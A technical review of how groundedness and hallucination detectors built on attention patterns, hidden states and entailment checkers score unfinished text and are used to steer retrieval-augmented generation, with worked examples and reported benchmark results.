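# Using internal groundedness detectors to steer retrieval-augmented generation as it happens

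## How a model writes from retrieved text, and how its writing can be steered

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's input. The model then answers using both the documents and what it learned in training. RAG is useful for questions about recent events, private records or specialised fields, where training data is sparse or out of date.

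Models sometimes write things that the retrieved documents do not support, so researchers have built detectors that score how likely a stretch of generated text is to have that support. Some detectors need only the numbers that the model already computes as it writes, so they can produce a score before the answer is complete. In detector-guided decoding, a program can use that score to choose between possible continuations, to go back and rewrite, or to stop.

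### Grounded is not the same as true

Sharma (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, divides a RAG system into a query encoder that turns the question into a search query, a retriever that ranks documents against that query, and a generator, the language model that writes the answer. Sharma approximates the probability of an answer y to a question x as the sum, over the top k documents d, of P(y | x, d) × P(d | x). P(d | x) is the retriever's estimate that document d is relevant. P(y | x, d) comes from the generator and is the only factor that detector-guided decoding changes.

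Suppose a user asks when the Harbour Street library reopened. The retriever finds one passage: "The Harbour Street library closed in March 2019 for roof repairs. It reopened in June 2021." The model answers that the library reopened in June 2021, after roof repairs costing £2 million. The passage supports the date and the repairs but not the cost, so the cost is ungrounded, even if the council did spend £2 million. If the passage had misprinted the reopening year as 2012 and the model had repeated it, the date would be grounded but false. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) draws the same distinction between groundedness and correctness.

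Marking claims as grounded takes some judgement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defines when an identified source supports a statement, first for self-contained statements and then for sentences that depend on their context, such as one that begins with "it". The grading instructions in *RankJudge* (2026) count paraphrase and reasonable inference from the text as grounded, but not invented details or extrapolation. Under that rule, "the library was closed for over two years" is grounded even though the passage doesn't put it that way. Evaluations usually split an answer into separate claims and report the share that are supported. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test on Canadian case law, does this and explicitly does not measure whether the answer is legally correct.

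An answer can be grounded in the retrieved text and still be false. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) placed a false statement, such as a wrong capital city, among unrelated true ones and asked small models to answer only from the text. Pythia-2.8B, a transformer like most deployed models, repeated the falsehood on 650 of 666 items, often on facts it got right without the text. Because it followed the text as the prompt asked, a perfect groundedness detector would have passed all 650 answers. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists stale, irrelevant and incomplete documents among the limits of retrieval, and these problems need to be fixed elsewhere in the system.

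A detector can address cases where the model has the right passage and still departs from it. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small model of that period, summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions with the relevant text supplied. GPT-4o judged 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct. Current models do much better, but those rates explain why the work began.

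### Producing text one token at a time

A language model generates tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. A program picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes the next distribution. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, p(y | x) = ∏ p(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x), where x is the input, yₜ is the token at step t, and y₍<t₎ is the answer before that token.

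The decoding algorithm determines how tokens are picked. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Beam search extends several partial answers at once, so it can find a more probable sequence that starts with a less probable token. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.5 or B with probability 0.4, and the best follow-up has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a sequence of probability 0.15, while a beam search that keeps two partial answers finds the sequence through B, with probability 0.36. But more search does not always give better output. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such algorithms, reports that exact search for the most probable output in machine translation often returned an empty string.

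Sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Raising the temperature setting gives less likely tokens a better chance of being drawn, and nucleus sampling restricts the draw to the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9. Randomness gives a program different candidates to choose from, but it can also lead to more factual errors. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, asked people to rate summaries from BART-large, a 406-million-parameter model. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, raters found no factual error in 45% of greedy summaries and 43.5% of beam-search summaries, but in only 32% of sampled ones. A method that samples several candidates and keeps the best-scored one therefore has to make up for this drop in accuracy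 before it can improve on greedy decoding.

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Each layer also contains attention heads. For every new token, a head assigns a weight to each position in the text so far, which includes the documents, the question and the answer up to that point. These weights sum to one and set how much each position contributes to what the head computes. Most internal detectors use hidden states and attention weights.

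An attention head needs a key vector and a value vector for every position. The key determines how much weight the position receives, and the value carries its content forward. Serving software stores these vectors instead of recomputing them. In the usual sequence, which Welleck and colleagues describe, one pass over the whole input fills the store, and each later step adds one token's entries. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Plug and Play Language Models* that the stored keys and values are the only route by which earlier text affects later predictions. So a program can delete the entries after a given token and resume from there as if the discarded text had never existed, without processing the documents again.

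### Propose, score, act

Detector-guided methods share one loop. The model generates one chunk of text or several alternatives, and the detector scores them. The program then appends a chunk to the answer, discards text and resumes from an earlier point, or ends the answer. The loop repeats until the answer ends.

In the library example, the model has written "The library reopened in June 2021" and proposes three continuations: ", after roof repairs", ", after roof repairs costing £2 million", and a full stop. A good detector gives the second continuation the lowest score, and the program drops it. The detector may well score the full stop highest, because ending the sentence adds no claim that could lack support, so choosing by groundedness alone can favour saying less.

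The unit is normally a chunk rather than a single token because the attention pattern at each step is fixed before the program picks a token. Chuang and colleagues explain that a score computed from this pattern therefore cannot distinguish one candidate token from another. Differences appear only after the model has processed several tokens of each candidate chunk.

The more familiar approach is to check the answer after the model finishes it. The checker can then use the complete text, and it can be slower and more thorough, but the only remaining options are to attach a warning, withhold the answer or generate another one. Acting during generation limits the repair to the faulty passage. It may also prevent later errors, because every token depends on the ones before it.

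It is not settled how much earlier errors contribute to later ones. The evidence closest to RAG comes from *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which measured how well the source text supported each part of long summaries. For Llama 3.1 8B working from 8,000-token Wikipedia texts, the average support score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. Human-written summaries of news articles showed no such decline at the end. By the final sentence, Llama's attention had shifted towards its own text. Mistral 7B showed no comparable shift and no consistent fall in support. This fits the idea that a model drifts away from its documents, but drift could happen without any early error.

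Two studies examine how errors are linked in closed-book answers, which a model writes from training alone with no documents supplied. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that claims following an unsupported claim were unsupported more often than claims following a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model tested and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The pattern held within answers containing both kinds of claim, so it isn't explained by some subjects being hard throughout, though it could still reflect hard patches within a subject. A second reason to act early is that semantic entropy, a detector that measures how far repeated samples disagree in meaning, gave scores about 30% lower on follow-on errors than on the first error of a run, which makes the first error the easiest for that kind of detector to catch.

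Sadi and colleagues took 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims, replaced the fact with the right one and let the model continue. The share of answers with later errors dropped from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well. After that change, 60.8% of continuations were free of errors, compared with 54.6% after the correct fact, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The benefit may come from interrupting the original line of elaboration. So when a system rewrites flagged text, fewer errors in the text that follows don't prove that the rewrite was correct.

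*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports a parallel result in chains of models that pass work to one another. Checks at each handover cut the share of surviving errors by 42.2 percentage points compared with the same checks at the end. However, none of these studies corrected an early error in an answer written from retrieved documents and then measured what followed, so the benefit of acting early in RAG remains a reasonable inference.

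### How to read a detector's accuracy

A detector's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the fraction of pairs, each with one grounded and one ungrounded sentence, in which the grounded sentence gets the higher score. For example, a detector might score six grounded sentences 0.50, 0.65, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, and four ungrounded ones 0.10, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.70. The grounded sentence scores higher in 21 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

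AUROC measures only ranking. To flag a sentence, a system also needs a threshold score, below which it treats the sentence as ungrounded. Recall is the share of ungrounded sentences it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of grounded sentences it flags.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| 0.60 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
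| 0.75 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |

A method that keeps the best of several candidates only needs the detector to rank them correctly. Methods that rewrite or stop the output also need a threshold, and their false positives add up over a long answer. If the detector wrongly flags 17% of grounded sentences, an answer of 40 grounded sentences would trigger about seven unnecessary interventions.

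### Earlier work on steering with classifiers

The practice of scoring text and adjusting the model as it writes predates the concern with groundedness. Dathathri and colleagues used a method called PPLM to steer GPT-2, an early language model. They steered it towards a topic with a list of words typical of that topic, and towards positive or negative sentiment with a classifier of only about a thousand parameters per attribute. Before each token, PPLM computed how strongly the text showed the desired attribute and shifted the model's stored keys and values in the direction that would raise that score. On its own, this soon produced unrealistic text that scored well on the classifier, so they added a term that kept the output close to the model's ordinary distribution. They also used the classifier to rank finished samples.

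*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) reweighted a model's token probabilities without changing its internals. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a next token given a desired attribute is proportional to the model's own probability for that token times the probability that text continuing from it will have the attribute. Yang and Klein trained a classifier to estimate the second factor, using unfinished texts labelled by whether the full text had the attribute. In completing Shakespearean couplets with correct metre and rhyme, FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0% for both PPLM and plain GPT-2. FUDGE's grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44.

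Wan and colleagues applied the idea to faithfulness in 2023, using external metrics that compare a summary with its source. Their first method, ranking, generated ten summaries by beam search and kept the one with the best metric score. Using a single metric improved scores on that metric but worsened them on others, so they combined several, weighted to match human judgements. Their second method, lookahead, completed the summary for each candidate token, scored the result for faithfulness, and added a multiple of that score to the log-probability of the text so far. On XSum, the share of summaries that raters judged free of factual error rose from 43.5% with plain beam search to 49.5% with ranking and 56.5% with lookahead. On CNN/DM, a news dataset where beam search already reached 98%, both methods gained half a point. Raters also found the lookahead summaries the most informative, although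 the ones for XSum stayed somewhat closer to the source's wording.

Lookahead took 3 seconds per summary, compared with 0.39 for greedy decoding. It spent much of that time generating text that was then discarded, because the metrics worked poorly on partial summaries and every candidate had to be completed. Wan and colleagues cut the time to 0.49 seconds by training a second model to imitate lookahead's output, but lost some of the gain in faithfulness. In 2024, Chuang and colleagues avoided the need for finished summaries by scoring chunks of eight tokens with a linear classifier on the lookback ratio. This ratio compares each head's attention to the supplied text with its attention to the answer so far.

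## Choosing a groundedness score that works on unfinished text

A detector can do well on finished answers and still be of little use for steering, because steering means acting on scores for incomplete text and often comparing continuations that differ by only a few words.

### What the score has to do

In the library example, the program chooses between ", after roof repairs" and ", after roof repairs costing £2 million", so the score can depend only on the prompt and the text written so far. Attention weights and hidden states meet this condition because each token in these models draws only on the tokens before it. Some detectors that use them still give a result only at the end. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how much the earlier text contributed to each segment of an answer,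 then flags the answer if the share of suspect segments passes a threshold. This method is better suited to checking a finished answer than to choosing between two phrases.

The score also has to work on chunks that mix supported and unsupported words. Fixed-length chunks don't follow the boundaries of claims, so a chunk such as "after roof repairs costing £2" contains both. If the program is choosing between candidates, the score has to rank alternative answers to the same question, and separating hard questions from easy ones doesn't help with that.

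Finally, the score has to arrive in time to steer generation. Asking a large model to judge every candidate would usually take far longer than writing the candidates. Detectors that reuse values the model has already computed are much faster. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes one that reads attention patterns and gives a score after every token, or every few tokens, with less than 8% overhead.

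### The lookback ratio

For one attention head at step t, let αᵢ be the weight that the head gives to position i. The input has N tokens and the model has already written t − 1 tokens. Chuang and colleagues compute two averages and combine them:

A(context) = (1/N) × the sum of αᵢ over the N input tokens

A(new) = (1/(t − 1)) × the sum of αᵢ over the t − 1 written tokens

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

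Suppose the input has 1,000 tokens, the model has written 50, and a head puts 80% of its attention on the input and the rest on the answer. The average attention per token is 0.0008 for the input and 0.004 for the answer, and the ratio of the first to their sum is 0.17. If the head's attention to the input drops to 40%, the ratio falls to 0.03. Both ratios look low because the input is much longer than the answer, so a ratio has to be compared with the usual values for that head, which a classifier can learn from examples.

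LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each token yields 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over the tokens in a chunk to get a vector v, and then apply logistic regression: P(grounded) = σ(w·v + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights w, one per head, and the constant b. For training data, they paid about $28 to have GPT-4o mark the ungrounded phrases in the model's own summaries and answers, and labelled a chunk ungrounded if it overlapped a marked phrase. They avoided an existing dataset that paired human-approved answers with errors written to order, because a classifier could have learned to recognise the source of the text rather than whether it was grounded.

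The learned weights show that a higher ratio pointed to grounded text for some heads and ungrounded text for others, so more attention to the documents does not always mean a better grounded answer. When Chuang and colleagues trained on answers to questions and tested on summaries, all heads together gave an AUROC of 0.853. The 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign gave 0.828, but the 100 with the most positive weights gave only 0.754. They suggest that the heads with negative weights may keep the answer consistent with itself.

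There is also some doubt about what the ratio measures. Models often attend heavily to a few tokens, called attention sinks, regardless of what those tokens mean. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that lookback detectors mostly pick up attention collapsing onto tokens the model has just written. Heavy attention to a sink in the prompt can also be mistaken for careful use of the documents.

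*AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related weakness in the lookback ratio. The ratio counts the whole prompt as context, including the system instructions and the question, so it can change when those do. The simplest alternative in *AggTruth* sums each head's attention over the retrieved passage alone. That sum tends to fall as the answer grows, because attention is spread over more text, so the classifier also receives the passage's share of the total length.

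They also argue that the features for token t should come from step t + 1, because the attention pattern at step t is fixed before the program picks token t. Without this correction, each token gets the features of the one before it. Scoring the last token of a candidate chunk therefore requires running the model for one more step.

### A probe on hidden states

A hidden-state probe has a similar structure. The program averages the hidden states of the chunk's tokens at one chosen layer and feeds the average to logistic regression. For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, this gives 4,096 inputs, four times as many as the lookback ratio. Chuang and colleagues trained such probes on layers 24, 28 and 32 of the model's 32.

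With so many inputs, a probe can easily memorise its training set. The clearest measurements come from *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026), which trained probes on 15,090 complete answers from RAGTruth, a set of answers from six models with unsupported phrases marked by people. With all the hidden-state dimensions and default settings, AUROC was as high as 0.9995 on the training data but only 0.786–0.851 on new answers. Compressing the hidden state to its 512 main directions of variation raised the test AUROC to 0.879–0.894. Keeping all the dimensions and tuning the penalty on large weights worked slightly better, at 0.886–0.900.

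Reading from just past the middle of the network gave the best results, and reading the final layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.054–0.078. Averaging over all the answer's tokens beat reading any single position by at least 0.07. Chuang and colleagues used late layers and did not compress the hidden states, so their comparison may understate what a hidden-state probe can do.

A builder should also split training and test data by prompt. Neighbouring eight-token windows share seven tokens, so a random split puts near-copies of the training examples into the test set and inflates the result.

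### SynCheck's mixture of signals

*Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Wu, Gu et al., 2024) presents SynCheck, a detector that scores each sentence as soon as the model finishes it. SynCheck uses several signals that miss different kinds of errors.

| Signal | What SynCheck computes for the sentence |
|---|---|
| Token likelihood | Lowest and average probability of the chosen tokens |
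| Entropy | Highest and average spread of the next-token distribution |
| Local intrinsic dimension | How the last token's hidden state sits among those of labelled examples, at three middle layers |
| Influence of the documents | Average divergence between predictions with and without the documents, and the number of tokens where it exceeds 3 |
| Entailment | Score from AlignScore, a small separate model that compares the sentence with the documents |

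Entropy is −Σ p log p over the vocabulary. It is zero when the model gives one token all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Wu and colleagues left out local intrinsic dimension for summaries and for text written from structured data because it did not help there.

To measure the documents' influence, SynCheck runs the model again on the same question and partial answer without the documents. If P is the distribution with the documents and Q is the one without, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)) over all tokens v. Suppose the documents raise the probability of "2021" as the reopening year from 0.02 to 0.9, and the other tokens keep their relative odds. The divergence is then about 3.2 using natural logarithms, so the documents clearly drove that choice. For the £2 million, the two distributions might be nearly identical. But they would also be nearly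 identical for a word such as "the", or for a supported fact that the model already knew, so a low divergence doesn't prove that a sentence is ungrounded.

A small classifier combines the signals. The best version, a neural network with 100 hidden units, averaged an AUROC of 0.831 on text from Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.867 on text from Mistral 7B Instruct across six tasks. Logistic regression scored 0.819 and 0.837. The lowest token probability alone, which an earlier system had used to decide when to retrieve more documents, scored about 0.62.

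However, SynCheck is only partly an internal detector, because its most important feature comes from AlignScore, a separate entailment model that takes the text of the sentence and the documents as input. AlignScore alone averaged 0.799 and 0.844, so SynCheck's other features added only two or three hundredths. Removing the divergence features lowered the averages by about the same amount.

SynCheck's gain over AlignScore varied by task. On the three tasks where people had marked the errors, it averaged 0.062 for Llama and 0.046 for Mistral. On the three biography tasks, it averaged close to zero, but another entailment model had supplied the labels, which may have favoured AlignScore. Even on the human-labelled tasks, a different entailment checker, MiniCheck, came within 0.015 of SynCheck when used alone. A team that can run a good entailment checker on every sentence should therefore measure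 how much the internal signals add before implementing them.

### From clean spans to sliding windows

The lookback ratio results above come from an easier task than steering. Chuang and colleagues first tested the classifier on spans that GPT-4o's annotations had already separated into grounded and ungrounded text. Those boundaries are unknown during generation, so the team repeated the test on every possible eight-token window. The table gives the AUROC when they trained each detector on one task and tested it on the other. The entailment checker had already been trained on about 731,000 examples from other datasets.

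| Detector | Tested on | Clean spans | 8-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.661 |
| Lookback ratio | Answers to questions | 0.820 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Summaries | 0.836 | 0.577 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Answers to questions | 0.847 | 0.588 |
| Entailment checker | Summaries | 0.766 | 0.571 |
| Entailment checker | Answers to questions | 0.586 | 0.618 |

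Part of the drop probably comes from dilution. If a head's ratio is 0.6 for seven supported tokens and 0.2 for one unsupported token, the window counts as ungrounded, but its average is 0.55, barely below normal. The entailment checker has a different problem, because a window often cuts a sentence into a fragment that makes no complete claim.

Changing the task also accounts for much of the loss. When Chuang and colleagues trained and tested on answers to questions, the layer-28 hidden-state probe scored 0.973 on windows and the lookback detector scored 0.871. The probe was therefore better than the lookback detector on its training task but much worse on a new one.

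Matys and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight-token windows from the same model, with different results. When detectors were trained on questions and tested on news summaries from CNN/DM, the lookback ratio again beat the layer-28 probe, 0.681 to 0.623. When they were trained on summaries and tested on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the lookback ratio fell to 0.521, close to guessing, and the probe scored 0.611. Their own passage-only attention score beat both, with 0.710 on CNN/DM and 0.660 on Natural Questions. The lookback ratio therefore does not reliably transfer to new tasks better than the probe. Even a detector scoring 0.710 would rank the wrong window first in nearly a third of pairs.

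Learning from the full attention pattern may help. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) treats tokens as points in a network and attention weights as the links between them, and trains a detector on the whole network. The detector beat both the lookback ratio and probes on the language model's activations when scoring summaries and document-based answers token by token.

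Scoring whole sentences, as SynCheck does, avoids cutting claims into fragments, but the model may write 20 or 30 tokens before the program detects a problem.

### Ranking candidates for one prompt

Most published AUROC figures pool answers to many different prompts. A detector can do well on these tests by recognising which prompts tend to produce errors, even if it can't tell a good answer from a bad one to the same prompt.

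Suppose a model writes ten candidates for an easy prompt, nine of them grounded, and ten for a hard prompt, one of them grounded. A detector scores every easy-prompt candidate 0.9 and every hard-prompt candidate 0.3. Across both prompts there are 100 pairs of a grounded and an ungrounded candidate. The detector ranks 81 correctly and one wrongly, and the other 18 are ties that count half each, so its pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each prompt, all the scores are equal, so its AUROC is 0.5 and a program using it to pick the best candidate would be picking at random.

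Rathmayr and colleagues measured some of this effect. The share of answers with unsupported content ranged from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B, so recognising a weaker model's style would raise a probe's pooled score. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.894 on the pooled test set, but averaged 0.857 when they scored each model's answers separately and 0.859 when they scored each of the three tasks separately. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664, since longer answers have more room for errors. Length explained little of the probe's result, which fell only to 0.881 when they compared answers of similar length.

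Even the lower figures don't directly measure how well a detector chooses between candidates. Each model answered each test prompt only once, so every comparison within one model's answers is between different prompts. Testing a detector for steering means sampling several continuations from the same point, labeling them, computing the AUROC among them, and averaging over many such points. The average has to exclude points where all or none of the continuations are grounded, because the detector's choice can't change the outcome there.

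### When to check

An ungrounded phrase is easiest to catch at its first token. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used RAGTruth's annotations of text from four models to group the tokens in each unsupported phrase by position. Entropy separated first tokens from supported text with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5.

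A plausible reason is that the model has several options when it starts to invent a detail, but few once it has started. Many numbers could follow "costing £", but after "costing £2" a word such as "million" is quite predictable, so the model's confidence in that word is little indication of whether the amount is grounded.

The unsupported phrases in this data had a median length of six to eight tokens, so the whole phrase may be complete by the time a program scores an eight-token chunk. Averaging over the chunk may also have hidden the signal from the phrase's first token. SynCheck partly avoids this because it uses the lowest probability and the highest entropy in a sentence, and one unusual token can change either.

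The result suggests monitoring entropy at every token, which takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the distribution. When entropy jumps, the program can run a better detector a few tokens later instead of waiting for the end of a fixed chunk. If that detector confirms the problem, the program should go back to before the jump and regenerate from there, because keeping the first invented token would make the model more likely to repeat the same phrase.

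Entropy alone is too unreliable to trigger a rewrite because it also rises where the model has several acceptable ways to continue, such as at the start of a new point. Suppose a threshold catches 70% of the first tokens of unsupported phrases and wrongly flags 20% of other tokens. In a 200-token answer with two unsupported phrases, it would catch one or two of them and raise about 40 false alarms. Snel and Oh also found that detectability varied a lot between answers. They tested only signals from the next-token distribution, so it remains unclear whether attention and hidden states show the same pattern.

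### Sparse features and early warnings

More recent detectors are designed to isolate the useful part of a hidden state. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many of these features match concepts people can recognise. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) uses these features to build a detector called RAGLens.

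RAGLens takes the highest value of each sparse feature across the whole answer. It keeps the 1,000 features most informative about whether the answer has errors, learns a curve relating each feature's value to the risk of error, and adds up the results. On RAGTruth answers from Llama 2 7B, it reached an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.746 for the best earlier method in the comparison. Raw hidden states did about as well when the detector could use many of their dimensions. Sparse features are useful mainly because a few of them carry most of the signal, so people can inspect what the detector relies on.

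Some of these features become active before an error. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B that responds to unsupported numbers and dates is already active on the word "of" in "at the age of", before the model has written any age. But a feature in Llama 2 13B linked to wrong opening hours usually becomes active only as the wrong time appears. The program can use an early feature as a warning to take care, but not to choose the next token, because every candidate follows the same prefix and so shares the same warning. To choose, the program has to score the text after the candidates diverge.

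A builder would need to adapt RAGLens for steering. It keeps each feature's highest value so far, so a feature that was active in the first sentence would count equally against every later continuation. Taking the maximum over only the new chunk would avoid this, but the classifier would need retraining on chunks because Xiong and colleagues trained and tested it on complete answers. Its accuracy also depends on the training and test tasks. The Llama 2 7B version reached 0.825 on answers to questions after training on summaries, but only 0.539 on summaries after training on text written from structured data. RAGLens also needs a sparse autoencoder for the model it is used with, and Xiong and colleagues had to train their own for three of the models they used.

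### Scoring with a second model

Internal detectors usually use the hidden states of the model that writes the answer, but companies that sell a model through an online service rarely give access to them. A detector can instead use the hidden states of a second, open model that reads the answer. Rathmayr and colleagues built their detector this way and call the second model an observer. It processes the documents, question and answer in a single pass without generating text, and a probe on its hidden states estimates whether the answer contains unsupported content.

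Three studies have used one model to score text that other models wrote. In 2024 Wu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to compute SynCheck's signals for text from other models and obtained average AUROCs of 0.805–0.855, although those signals included the entailment checker. Xiong and colleagues also ran RAGLens on text from other models, and it did better than directly asking the models reading the text for a verdict. Rathmayr and colleagues used ordinary hidden states alone, and their probes reached 0.879–0.894 across four observers on the pooled test set. Asking the same observers directly whether the answer had unsupported content gave only 0.418–0.728, though the team tried just one prompt. For the two closed models in the data, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the team's best probe reached 0.824 and 0.811. Leaving a model's answers out of training changed the result by about 0.02 at most.

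A program could steer a closed model by requesting several continuations, scoring each with the observer, and sending the chosen one back as the start of the next request. This works only if the service lets users continue from a partial answer. On an A100 graphics processor, each scoring pass took 60 milliseconds with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 198 milliseconds with a 14-billion-parameter one. Eight candidates for each of 25 chunks would need 200 passes, which would take the smaller observer 12 seconds if they ran one after another. Storing the observer's keys and values for the documents should cut this time considerably, because the observer would then read only the new text on each pass.

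Rathmayr and colleagues tested only finished answers, so it is unknown how well an observer scores partial ones. Their probes' AUROC also fell by 0.02–0.16 when the observer ran at a different numerical precision from the one used in training.

Moving a detector to a new model is difficult even when the model's weights are available, because heads in the same position can behave differently in different models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues matched heads by position in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, compared their lookback ratios on the same ungrounded token, and found almost no correlation (r = 0.04). Chuang and colleagues had earlier used linear regression to map one model's heads to another's. Using this mapping, a detector trained on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 scored 0.735 on clean spans in summaries from the 13-billion version, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained on the larger model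 itself. LEMON doesn't need to match heads, because its score doesn't depend on their order within a layer, so it can run on models that weren't used to train it. In tests on 16 models, it beat the strongest alternative by up to 0.14 AUROC. The tests covered both ungrounded or false text and attempts to bypass safety rules.

A detector that works across models reduces the need for new labels, but labels from the intended task still matter. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on much larger question-answering sets, with up to 428,619 examples, but these had no documents and rougher labels. Probes trained on the 15,090 RAGTruth answers scored at least 0.08 AUROC higher for all four observers. For steering, the closest match would be labelled continuations sampled from the system's own prompts, some of which could be held out for the within-prompt test.

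## Sampling several continuations and keeping the best-scored one

A direct way to act on a groundedness score is to sample several versions of the next few words from the model and keep the one that scores highest. Lookback Lens Guided Decoding, which Chuang and colleagues built in 2024, does this with their lookback-ratio classifier. The classifier only selects which sampled text goes into the answer, and the model's weights and next-token probabilities stay the same.

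### One round of the loop

Each round starts from the end of the text written so far:

1. The model samples k chunks independently. The main experiment used eight chunks of eight tokens, with a temperature of 0.9 and nucleus sampling at 0.95.
2. The program averages each head's lookback ratio over the chunk.
3. The classifier turns these averages into a probability that the chunk is grounded.
4. The program appends the chunk with the highest probability, discards the rest and begins the next round.

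The loop ends when the model produces its end-of-answer token or reaches the length limit. Step 4 does not use the model's probability for a chunk, so it keeps an improbable chunk if that chunk's attention pattern scores best. The lookahead method of Wan and colleagues, by contrast, added its faithfulness score to the log-probability of the text.

*Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Chuang, 2026) shows some of the candidate continuations for a summary of a news article about Beyoncé topping a Forbes list of the highest-paid female musicians. Greedy decoding produced a summary that put her earnings at $100 million, a figure not in the article. In the guided version, an opening about the biggest year of her career scored 0.99, one about her first place on the list scored 0.97, and one that put her earnings at $30 million scored 0.65. Later in the summary, a continuation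 about endorsement deals and a surprise album scored 0.94, while two that gave total earnings of $80 million and $100 million scored 0.12 and 0.05.

The invented $30 million shows how selection differs from filtering. A filter that rejected chunks scoring below 0.5 would have kept it, but selection dropped it because other openings scored higher. If all the others had scored lower, selection would have kept it.

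### Why the loop needs chunks

All candidates for the next token share one attention pattern, so the detector can't be used to choose between single tokens. In the library example, the tokens "2" and "3" would get identical scores after "costing £".

The ratios from the first step are the same for all eight candidates, so only the other seven steps can separate them. The eighth token has no effect on the score, because no later step has processed it. If only the last token of a chunk is invented, the detector can't react until the next round, when that token is already in the answer. Running the model for one more step per candidate, as Matys and colleagues recommend for attention features in general, would let the eighth token affect the score.

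### What selection did for accuracy

Chuang and colleagues trained the detector only on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's summaries of about 1,000 CNN/DM news articles. They then used it to steer the same model on a new news source, summarizing 1,000 XSum articles, and on a new task, answering 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with three documents, and only the middle one contained the answer. GPT-4o judged whether each summary was free of unsupported content. They counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer.

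The team also ran the same loop with other detectors. Each chose among eight sampled chunks of eight tokens. The table gives the percentage correct.

| What chose the chunk | XSum | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (greedy decoding) | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Lookback ratio | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Hidden states, layer 24 | 47.5 | 73.9 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 48.9 | 73.0 |
| Hidden states, layer 32 | 48.3 | 73.9 |
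| Entailment checker, about 731,000 training examples | 59.0 | 74.2 |
| Entailment checker, trained on the team's own labels | 44.1 | 72.5 |

On XSum, the lookback detector cut the number of faulty summaries from 510 to 414. The hidden-state detectors brought no improvement with the same sampling settings and number of candidates. So the gain comes from how the lookback detector chose among candidates, not from sampling alone.

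The team did not report how often summaries were correct when the program picked a chunk at random, which would have been a useful control. In the 2023 study by Wan and colleagues, sampling produced far fewer error-free XSum summaries than greedy decoding did. If LLaMA-2 behaved similarly, the hidden-state detectors were making up for accuracy lost to sampling, and the lookback detector's advantage over a random pick was larger than 9.6 points. Anyone repeating the experiment can check this by running the loop once with random scores.

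The Natural Questions result is harder to attribute to the lookback ratio. Every detector in the table beat greedy decoding there, including the entailment checker that made XSum summaries worse. The lookback detector beat two of the hidden-state detectors by only 0.3 points, or about eight questions. Part of the gain may come from something common to all these runs. For example, sampled answers might be longer, which would give them more chances to contain the reference string. The differences are also small enough for chance to matter.

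The stronger entailment checker matched the lookback detector, although it is a small model, with 86 million parameters, and reads only text, not the generating model's internals. It started from the same base model as the checker that scored 44.1% but was trained on different data. Its AUROC on eight-token windows from summaries had been well below the lookback detector's, so that pooled figure was a poor guide to how well it would steer generation.

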